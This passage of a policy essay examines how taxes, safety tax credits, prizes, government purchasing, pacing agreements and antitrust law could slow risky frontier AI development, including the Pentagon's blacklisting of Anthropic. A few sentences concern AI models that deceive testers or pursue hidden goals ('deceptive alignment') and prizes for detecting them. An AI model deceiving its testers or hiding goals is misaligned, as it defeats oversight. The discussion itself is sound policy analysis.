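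The government can offer to pay for losses above what private insurers will cover. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson, mainly so that businesses will keep adopting AI. A free guarantee would leave developers and insurers with no reason to prevent the losses the government had promised to pay. Charging every developer the same fee wouldn't help much. Trout expects that kind of fund to create the worst moral hazard, citing the American oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel however carefully a company handles its oil. A government that backs AI insurance should charge more for riskier models, which requires having its own inspectors inside the developers.

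## Changing the price of speed and safety: taxes, subsidies and public purchasing

A government can also make developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong, without relying on a court or an insurer. Economists call this a corrective charge, or a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Whoever imposes a cost on others pays the state an equal amount, as with a fuel tax that matches the damage from exhaust fumes. Governments can also subsidize safety work or refuse to buy from careless developers.

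### What to charge for

In the early-release example, the developer gains $10 billion by adding 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $20 billion, or $1 billion for every 0.01 percentage points of added risk. Any charge above $10 billion would also stop the release, but the government would need to know the developer's gain to set one on that basis. If the charge equals the expected harm, the government doesn't need to know the gain, because the developer compares it with the charge.

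A charge that rises with the risk also rewards testing. If $3 billion of testing cuts the charge from $20 billion to $5 billion, the developer tests, releases early and keeps $2 billion. A flat charge of $12 billion gives the developer no reason to test, because it owes the same amount whether or not it does.

But someone has to estimate the risk to set the charge. If officials believe it is 0.05 percentage points when it is really 0.2, they charge $5 billion, the developer releases the model, and society loses about $10 billion. Nobody can currently distinguish between risks of these two sizes, so in practice a government would probably charge for something it can count.

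Compute is the easiest input to measure, because a few cloud companies rent out most of it and send bills that tax officials can check. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months come to $69.8 billion, mostly for compute, so a 10% tax would cost it up to $7 billion a year. But the company would owe that money whether it released its next model in January or in April, so the tax would barely change the reward for early release. The tax would mainly make future models smaller or delay them. It would also make safety research more expensive, and it wouldn't cover progress that comes from better algorithms or from chips in other countries.

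A charge on training runs above a certain size would not apply to customer service or most safety research. Developers could avoid it by splitting the work into smaller runs or by improving a model after its main training.

Revenue is simple to tax because companies already report it. A 20% tax would take $2 billion of the $10 billion gain, which isn't enough to stop the release. A revenue tax would also miss a model that the developer keeps for its own research, and so would a charge on use. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* discusses one such charge, Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax on each request that other software sends to a language model. The tax is meant to discourage people from leaving models running in a loop without supervision.

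Taxes suit harms that happen often. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes tax incentives to limit problems such as copyright infringement and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Officials could count these problems and adjust the rate each year, which they can't do with a catastrophe that has never happened.

One compromise is a refundable charge. The developer in the example would owe $12 billion at release but get $7 billion back if independent testers confirmed that it had done the $3 billion of testing. It would then gain $2 billion by testing and releasing. The government would still need a rough idea of the developer's gain, and would have to know which tests are worth doing, but it wouldn't have to measure the remaining risk.

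### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A compute tax might not even reduce risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model two developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win a fixed reward, and a disaster hurts both. For each developer:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

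safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves results. The important symbol is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model becomes more capable. "Safety" here means the odds against that developer causing a disaster, so a safety value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

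When the two developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and compute becomes cheap enough that a developer doubles the amount it uses for both safety and capability. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to about 4.8 to 1 (83%). If θ is 2, they fall to about 2.8 to 1 (74%), because the extra capability adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

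Nobody knows which case applies to frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. That finding favours cheap compute, but it concerned chatbots' answers and is weak evidence about whether far more capable AI agents will stay under control. Developers in the model also choose only once, so it can't capture any benefit from more expensive compute giving safety researchers a few more years.

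A government could instead subsidize one developer's compute. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can be almost perfectly safe. This result assumes that the reward for winning doesn't grow with performance, and a subsidy that large comes close to creating a monopoly. A small subsidy can increase the risk, because the recipient speeds up and its rival cuts precautions to keep pace.

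The more careful developer may not be the right one to subsidize. Subsidizing it works if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if it is more careful because it fears a disaster more, subsidizing its rival is often better, because the careful developer won't cut its precautions much when it falls behind, while its rival would. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically.

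In the model, recipients can use cheap compute for anything, so the authors suggest studying discounts for developers that commit to a level of safety. CNAS has a related proposal that would cost the government little. Developers would have to meet basic safety and security conditions to get official approval for AI infrastructure, such as a new data centre.

### Slowing adoption until the risks are clearer

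Taxes can also slow the spread of a technology while people find out how dangerous it is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make this case in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, businesses should adopt a risky new technology gradually, and speed up if no disaster occurs. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. The same tax on every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries.

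As an invented example, suppose a technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for ten years, with a 20% chance of doing $400 billion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now is worth $20 billion on average ($100 billion − 0.2 × $400 billion). If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth $72 billion on average (0.8 × $90 billion), despite the lost year of benefits.

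The case for waiting depends on learning something during the year, since otherwise the delay wastes $10 billion. It also depends on the damage being permanent. If the damage were reversible, people could adopt the technology now and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If people discover the dangers mainly by using the technology, a small trial would be better than a delay for everyone.

The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, calls policies designed to slow AI adoption "foolish" and blames slow adoption of software for part of Japan's economic stagnation since 1990. It was discussing AI's effect on jobs, where mistakes are easier to reverse. Its argument supports leaving ordinary business software untaxed, but is weak against slowing the few uses of AI that could cause permanent harm.

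### Tax credits for safety research

Subsidies avoid some of the political resistance to taxes. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel observe that American policymakers see AI as a race with China and reject anything that slows their own companies. They also say that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and "recapture", in which the government takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work.

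The credit copies the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax break for research on rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that these companies already had plenty of money, and the tax break changed how they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases followed. He thinks AI developers need a similar push, and gives the example of OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured but left the team with 1% to 2%.

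A credit can change a developer's decision only if that decision is already close. In the early-release example, a 25% credit lowers the cost of testing from $3 billion to $2.25 billion, but a developer that pays for none of the harm still gains nothing by testing. The credit does more when combined with strict liability, under which testing would reduce the expected losses of a developer worth $1.5 trillion by $2.25 billion. Any credit above 25% would then make testing worthwhile, and the state would pay a little over $750 million to remove $15 billion of expected harm.

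Capability research can already qualify for the general US research tax credit, so a safety credit would change priorities only if it were more generous. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, OpenAI wants more of its rented computing to count towards the general credit. That change would make capability research cheaper too. Any credit is worth little at first to a developer that owes no tax, unless the government pays it out in cash.

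#### Relabelled spending

The biggest weakness of a safety credit is that the developer decides what to call safety research. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on real safety research and another $1.5 billion on making its models follow instructions better, which customers want anyway. With a 25% credit, the developer gets an extra $375 million if it also labels the $1.5 billion as safety research, without changing any of its projects.

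Arbel argues that it would be irrational for developers to divert a modest safety credit to extra capability research, because they already have every reason to fund that research and doing so would damage their reputation. But a company can relabel capability work as safety work without diverting any money, and it can honestly believe that following instructions is a safety feature. Arbel himself notes that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. His plan with Eyal-Cohen includes audits, which would have to separate safety work from capability work project by project.

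The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a rival plan, a 25% tax credit with two further protections. Developers would have to spend more on security research than they did the year before and publish their findings, apart from sensitive details. Publication lets outsiders judge whether the work is really security research, and lets competitors use it.

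The comparison with last year limits relabelling, because a company can reclassify the same project only once. But if the credit covers only the increase, it also weakens the incentive for honest companies. Spending an extra $100 million this year earns a $25 million credit but raises next year's baseline by $100 million. A company that keeps increasing its spending therefore gets $25 million less next year, and its only gain is having the money a year earlier. A fixed baseline, such as average spending over the three years before the law, would avoid this problem.

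#### Credits for buyers, and taking the money back

Arbel suggests that customers of certified AI models might get a tax credit of, say, 10%. This would reward safety in proportion to sales and put uncertified competitors, including foreign ones, at a disadvantage. But if all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had qualified, the credit would have cost about $1.7 billion for that quarter alone.

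The certificate would cover properties such as resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. No test can reliably rule that out yet. Arbel would start with basic requirements and update them once or twice a year, but developers would have a strong financial incentive to keep them easy to meet.

Recapture, or taking back a tax credit, partly protects the government from paying for failure. Harpaz (2026), reviewing other work by Eyal-Cohen, explains that tax breaks can turn the public into an "involuntary insurer" of private risks. But a 0.2% chance of losing a $750 million credit after a catastrophe adds only $1.5 million to the developer's expected costs. Recapture is more useful against false claims that an audit can catch.

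An earlier draft of the plan also included tax surcharges for unsafe developers. Narotzki, who reviewed it, reports that the two authors acknowledge that there are no agreed safety measures, that tax officials have limited expertise and that companies may move abroad.

### Shrinking the prize for winning

Taxes can also make winning the race less valuable. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* proposes taxing the AI profits of developers, or of any business that uses certain models, and spending the money on non-profit safety research. The effect depends heavily on the form of the tax. In Gan's race formula, the reduction in risk that a lab demands before it will accept another month of delay depends partly on the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. A tax that takes the same percentage of all profits leaves that share unchanged.

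The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which three labs each have a $1 trillion business at stake and compete for a $3 trillion prize.

| Arrangement | Risk reduction a lab demands for one month's delay |
|---|---|
| No tax | 8.25% |
| 50% tax on all profits | 8.25% |
| 50% tax on the prize only | 5.75% |
| 90% tax on the prize only | 2.1% |
| Labs share half the prize equally | 4.5% |

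Sharing half the prize among the labs works better than taxing half of it away. Both make a head start worth less, but sharing also gives each lab more to lose in a catastrophe.

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a voluntary alternative to a tax. A developer promises in advance to give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year. Because the promise costs almost nothing today, developers may accept it more readily than a tax, but signing it is also weak evidence of good intentions. The clause could also be hard to enforce, because a company with profits that large would have just become one of the most powerful organizations in history.

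Neither a tax nor a promise to share affects rewards other than money, such as the fame of a historic discovery. The wish to beat a rival might even get stronger if only some developers had made that promise.

### Paying for results

With a prize, the state pays only if the work succeeds. Suppose it offers $1 billion for a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers. A team that would need to spend $200 million and has a 30% chance of success has an expected payout of $300 million, so the attempt is worthwhile. The team doesn't need any customers, and the state can make publication a condition of payment, so that every developer can use the method. But a university group may not have $200 million to spend up front, and a grant would suit it better.

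An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or is in short supply. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 for each early dose and agreed to supply later ones for at most $3.50. In a 2020 review of the scheme, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunized children, and estimated that about 700,000 lives had been saved. At least two of the vaccines were already close to approval when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that such commitments expand production than that they lead to new inventions.

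In a faster example from the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government promised Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion in July 2020 for 100 million doses of a vaccine if regulators authorized it. Arbel cites the wider program, Operation Warp Speed, as a model for AI.

Vaccine buyers could use clinical trials to check whether a product worked. A prize for detecting deception needs an equally good test, and the obvious one is to train models with hidden goals and see which entries find them. But an entry might do well because it recognizes how those models were trained, and then fail on a model that developed a hidden goal by itself. The state could reduce this problem by testing entries on models the entrants have never seen, and by withholding part of the prize until the method has worked on later, more capable models.

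Arbel would also offer prestige, through a presidential safety medal for about three organizations a year and a public leaderboard. He cites a voluntary American safety program whose member workplaces have injury rates about half their industries' averages. Workplaces have to meet the program's standards to join, so many were probably safer to begin with. He also argues that companies can't reliably fake prestige, but an unsafe company could still rank well on a leaderboard if the tests were poor.

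### Governments as customers

A government can put safety requirements in its own contracts. CNAS recommends this as a way to signal demand for safe AI. It also recommends mandatory reports to the government on the most severe risks, including those from models that developers use only internally. Arbel would reward developers that lead on safety with priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data.

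The value of government contracts limits how much public purchasing can influence developers. Losing $500 million of government business wouldn't deter a developer that gains $10 billion by releasing early. Contract terms have more influence if other customers copy them, or if the government extends them to its contractors.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has already used this power against Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using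 its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The administration relied on two laws, and Anthropic has won in court on one and lost on the other. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the California judge found the designation baseless and called it "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate order, two to one. The law behind that order covers interference by "any person", so the majority didn't require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion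 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements about AI safety.

The appeals court counted two incidents against Anthropic, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had declined some questions from researchers at a government agency, and the company had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

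For now, the California ruling blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts and its contractors' work on them. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

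The government's supporters argue that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but thinks the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a veto creates. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in non-military work.

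Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But its total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. A smaller developer that depended on military work might have dropped its usage limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government exclude other American suppliers whose usage limits conflict with its needs. A legislature that wants public purchasing to reward caution should therefore write the safety conditions into law and protect suppliers from being blacklisted for keeping their own usage limits.

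### Comparing the measures

If officials can't estimate the risk, prizes and refundable charges have an advantage over a charge based directly on risk, because they only require officials to recognize good work. Compute taxes require even less knowledge, but they could either improve or reduce safety.

| Measure | What the government needs to know | How a developer could evade it | Cost to the state |
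|---|---|---|---|
| Charge based on risk | The chance and size of a catastrophe | Produce flattering risk estimates | Raises money |
| Refundable charge | Which tests are worth doing, and roughly what early release earns | Do the tests badly | Raises some money |
| Compute tax | How much compute each developer uses | Move abroad, or get more out of each chip | Raises money |
| Safety research credit | Which projects are really safety research | Relabel other work | Grows with every claim, honest or not |
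| Credit for buyers | Which models are safe | Pass the test without being safe | Up to billions of dollars a year |
| Tax on exceptional profits | Who won, and how much they earned | Shift profits abroad, or use the AI without selling it | Raises money, but only after someone wins |
| Prize or purchase commitment | What success would look like | Build something that works only in the test | Little unless someone succeeds |
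| Safety terms in contracts | Whether a supplier meets them | Give up the contract | Higher prices and fewer suppliers |

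## Setting a common pace: agreements, regulation and competition law

A developer that spends longer on testing can lose business to rivals that don't, and taxes, liability and insurance only partly change that. A common rule makes rivals wait too. It could come from a law or an agreement among developers, and competition law treats the two very differently.

### What one developer can achieve alone

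Gan uses his three-lab model to compare one lab slowing down with a rule that binds all three. At the start, each lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Compute the restrained lab spends on capability research | Rivals' response | Probability of catastrophe if only one lab slows | Probability if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
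| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint reduces risk by only 27% to 30% as much as the common rule does. Most of that reduction comes from nearly removing one of three equal sources of danger, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 61% if the other two carry on as before. In the first row, the other four points come from the rivals slowing down, because each is now more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose if a catastrophe occurs.

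When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small change in that assumption could reverse the rivals' response.

A promise by all three labs would not hold in this model either, because each would gain by breaking it. But real developers can react to each other, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* these reactions can sustain pacing without a law if each firm quickly notices when the other speeds up. A voluntary agreement therefore needs at least good monitoring.

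When Anthropic delayed its next model in autumn 2026, its rivals did not obviously do the same. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it follows its own safety rules. Developers in democratic countries would then agree to common standards and to limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

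The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes several forms the limits could take. Developers could cap training compute, restrict how they structure training runs, or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software unaided at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer went further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted developers to begin setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

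His second essay, published on November 30, asks for a federal law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
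- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
- Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

#### What a waiting period costs

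Researchers could still use the previous model during the 60 to 90 days, so the time the developer would lose by waiting depends on how much faster they would work with the new one. If they would work 25% faster, a 75-day wait would set the developer back 15 days, because the new model would let them do the same work in 60 days. If they would work three times as fast, the developer would lose 50 days.

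The wait therefore delays research little while each new model is only a slightly better assistant, and much more if recursive self-improvement takes off. A fixed cap on compute doesn't adjust in this way. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, which would set it back about three days if the new model made research 25% faster.

A developer could weaken the rule by training a series of models, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. It could also describe capability research as safety work, as it might to claim a tax credit. The law would need to set a fixed starting point for measuring progress, and inspectors would need records of which model each research team used and for what.

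#### OpenAI's statement, the White House Accord and Congress

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such limits would be hardest to enforce where a model is furthest ahead of humans, because people struggle to grade work they couldn't do themselves.

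Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not require companies to publish the audits, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

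Gan estimates that, without a limit on speed, audits that led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Because greater safety also makes speed less dangerous, the labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research, the probability would be 4%. On these figures, the accord could still be worth having, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit on speed.

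Congress has been working on similar safeguards. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits twice a year and report serious incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Its sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, contains the rules on catastrophic risk (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November one of the bill's authors was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

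#### Who checks, and what a breach costs

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | The rate of progress, by agreement | Evaluators inside each developer | Rivals may speed up too |
| Amodei's November essay | Using a new model to build the next one; models too capable for their level of safety | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A regulator can block training, internal use or release |
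| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new model to build the next one | Mainly Anthropic | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord | Nothing about speed | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Nothing about speed | Outside auditors | Fines of up to $1 million a day |

The fines in the June draft would be far too small to enforce a speed limit. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic up to $4 billion in sales, or about $95 million a day. A developer that cared only about money would pay a fine of $1 million a day to avoid that loss. The power to block a release is a much stronger deterrent, because it stops the developer from earning anything by selling the model. But it may not deter a developer from secretly using a model for research.

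Outside checks may also be weaker than they sound. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a determined developer could easily game a risk report. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate one for its own use. He also says developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Limited access is a serious problem for a speed limit in particular, because the trade secrets developers most want to protect are often about how they train models.

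### When rivals may agree to slow down

#### The United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a developer that decides on its own to wait, even if it hopes others will follow. But if three chief executives promise each other that they will delay their next models by three months, they have made an agreement, whether or not they write it down.

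A court then has to decide how closely to examine the agreement. Some kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", so the court condemns them without considering their purpose or effects. It judges others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a promise to slow development as a limit on output, which is usually illegal per se. A safety argument would then be unlikely to save the agreement. Developers would face less legal risk if they did safety research together but each set its own timetable.

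The rule of reason might not help developers much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can decide otherwise. Developers who claimed that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

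Companies can be fined up to $100 million, and sometimes more, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone whose business or property suffers can sue for three times the loss. One lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Developers have several ways to reduce the legal danger, but none clearly covers an agreement on speed:

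- The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. Its answer does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs.
- In 2014 the federal competition authorities said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* thinks this is a useful model for warnings about AI vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.
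- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and standard-setting. Groups that notify the government also face only single damages. But the act does not generally protect an agreement that restricts what members research outside the joint project.

According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, asks for new guidelines with "safe harbors", kinds of cooperation that the authorities promise not to challenge. Another group suggested a safe harbor for research partners with up to 25% of the market. The leading AI developers' combined share would probably exceed that.

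A law that orders every developer to wait avoids most of the difficulty with competition law, because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals. American courts generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they lobby together for a law. Developers may therefore be free to ask Congress together for a limit on the pace of development that they couldn't legally agree on among themselves.

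#### The European Union

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. The European Commission doesn't have to find a formal agreement, since coordinated conduct or an exchange of information can be enough, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes in a discussion of pricing software. A meeting where developers tell each other their release plans could therefore be risky even if nobody promises anything.

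In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to hold back technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.) The carmakers could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers could make a similar deal about safety, such as agreeing not to test more than the law requires. This is a good reason not to approve every agreement that companies present as caution.

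An agreement that restricts competition is lawful in Europe if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Consumers would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but the developers would have to show that their delay reduces the risk and that a milder measure, such as shared testing, wouldn't be enough. They generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance. If they get it wrong, they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and an American exemption wouldn't protect them.

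### What an exemption would have to say

Amodei's first essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and requests for an exemption began almost as soon as he published it. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

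Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower exemption, which would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It wouldn't let them agree on a pace. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the exemption had been added to the annual defence bill by September. Congress had not finished that bill at the start of December.

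Officials have mostly been unenthusiastic about antitrust exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought his company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

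These views are partly compatible with Amodei's request. Existing law probably allows developers to share warnings and testing methods, but it is much less likely to allow them to agree on when to train their next models. Developers that want to agree on training schedules need more than encouraging remarks from officials about sharing warnings and testing methods.

Only Congress could fully protect developers, because an agency's promise not to sue doesn't bind private plaintiffs. A statutory exemption would need to list what developers may discuss, such as waiting periods, capability thresholds, security and incidents. It should exclude prices, customers, wages and the supply of existing models. Otherwise developers could use a pause in new releases to raise prices, and customers would lose the benefit of price cuts like those OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

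Any developer should be able to join on the same terms. aicentral warns that companies that help set a safety threshold gain influence over whether competitors' models pass it. An agency should therefore approve the thresholds and publish its reasons. An expiry date would make Congress check whether developers had used the extra time to reduce risk.

A precedent dates from 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Government officials ran the meetings, and companies that followed the approved plan had a defence against antitrust suits. A similar arrangement for AI would need officials who understood the technology well enough to notice a bad deal. It would also bind only the developers that chose to join, whereas a law could bind them all. An antitrust exemption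 would be most useful as a temporary measure, or for working out technical details that legislators can't write into a statute.

### Fewer developers, or a public one

Mergers would also reduce the number of companies in the race. In Gan's model, cutting the number of labs from three to two lowers the risk to 53%, but even a common rule that delays all three labs by at most 12 months lowers it slightly more, to 47%, and keeps them all in business.

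A merger would also be harder to reverse than a speed limit. Congress could repeal a limit that proved unnecessary, but breaking up a merged company could take years. American law lets the government challenge mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and safety would be an unusual defence. A legislature that allowed such a merger anyway would need some control over prices and over how the larger company used its power.

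A government could instead enter the market, alone or with other countries. A public laboratory would not need to please investors, so it could spend more time on safety research and give the results away. Its staff would also learn enough about frontier models to inspect private developers. But if private companies carried on as before, the government would have added another competitor. Adding a fourth lab makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model, though this assumes that the newcomer wants the prize as much as the others do, and a government that sees AI as a military race might want it more.

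A public laboratory that tried to match private developers would cost an enormous amount. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion, roughly as much as the United States spends on its military in a year. One that only tested models and did safety research would cost far less and wouldn't add to the race. If the government took over all frontier development, the race at home would end, but whoever held office would control a very powerful technology.

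### Would a speed limit protect the leaders?

Many critics suspect that developers want regulation because it would keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

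Sacks's test doesn't work very well, because a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first. Gan's figures suggest that a developer slowing down alone would lose business and achieve little. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait are some evidence of sincerity, but commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) ask whether the delay just coincided with a natural gap between training runs.

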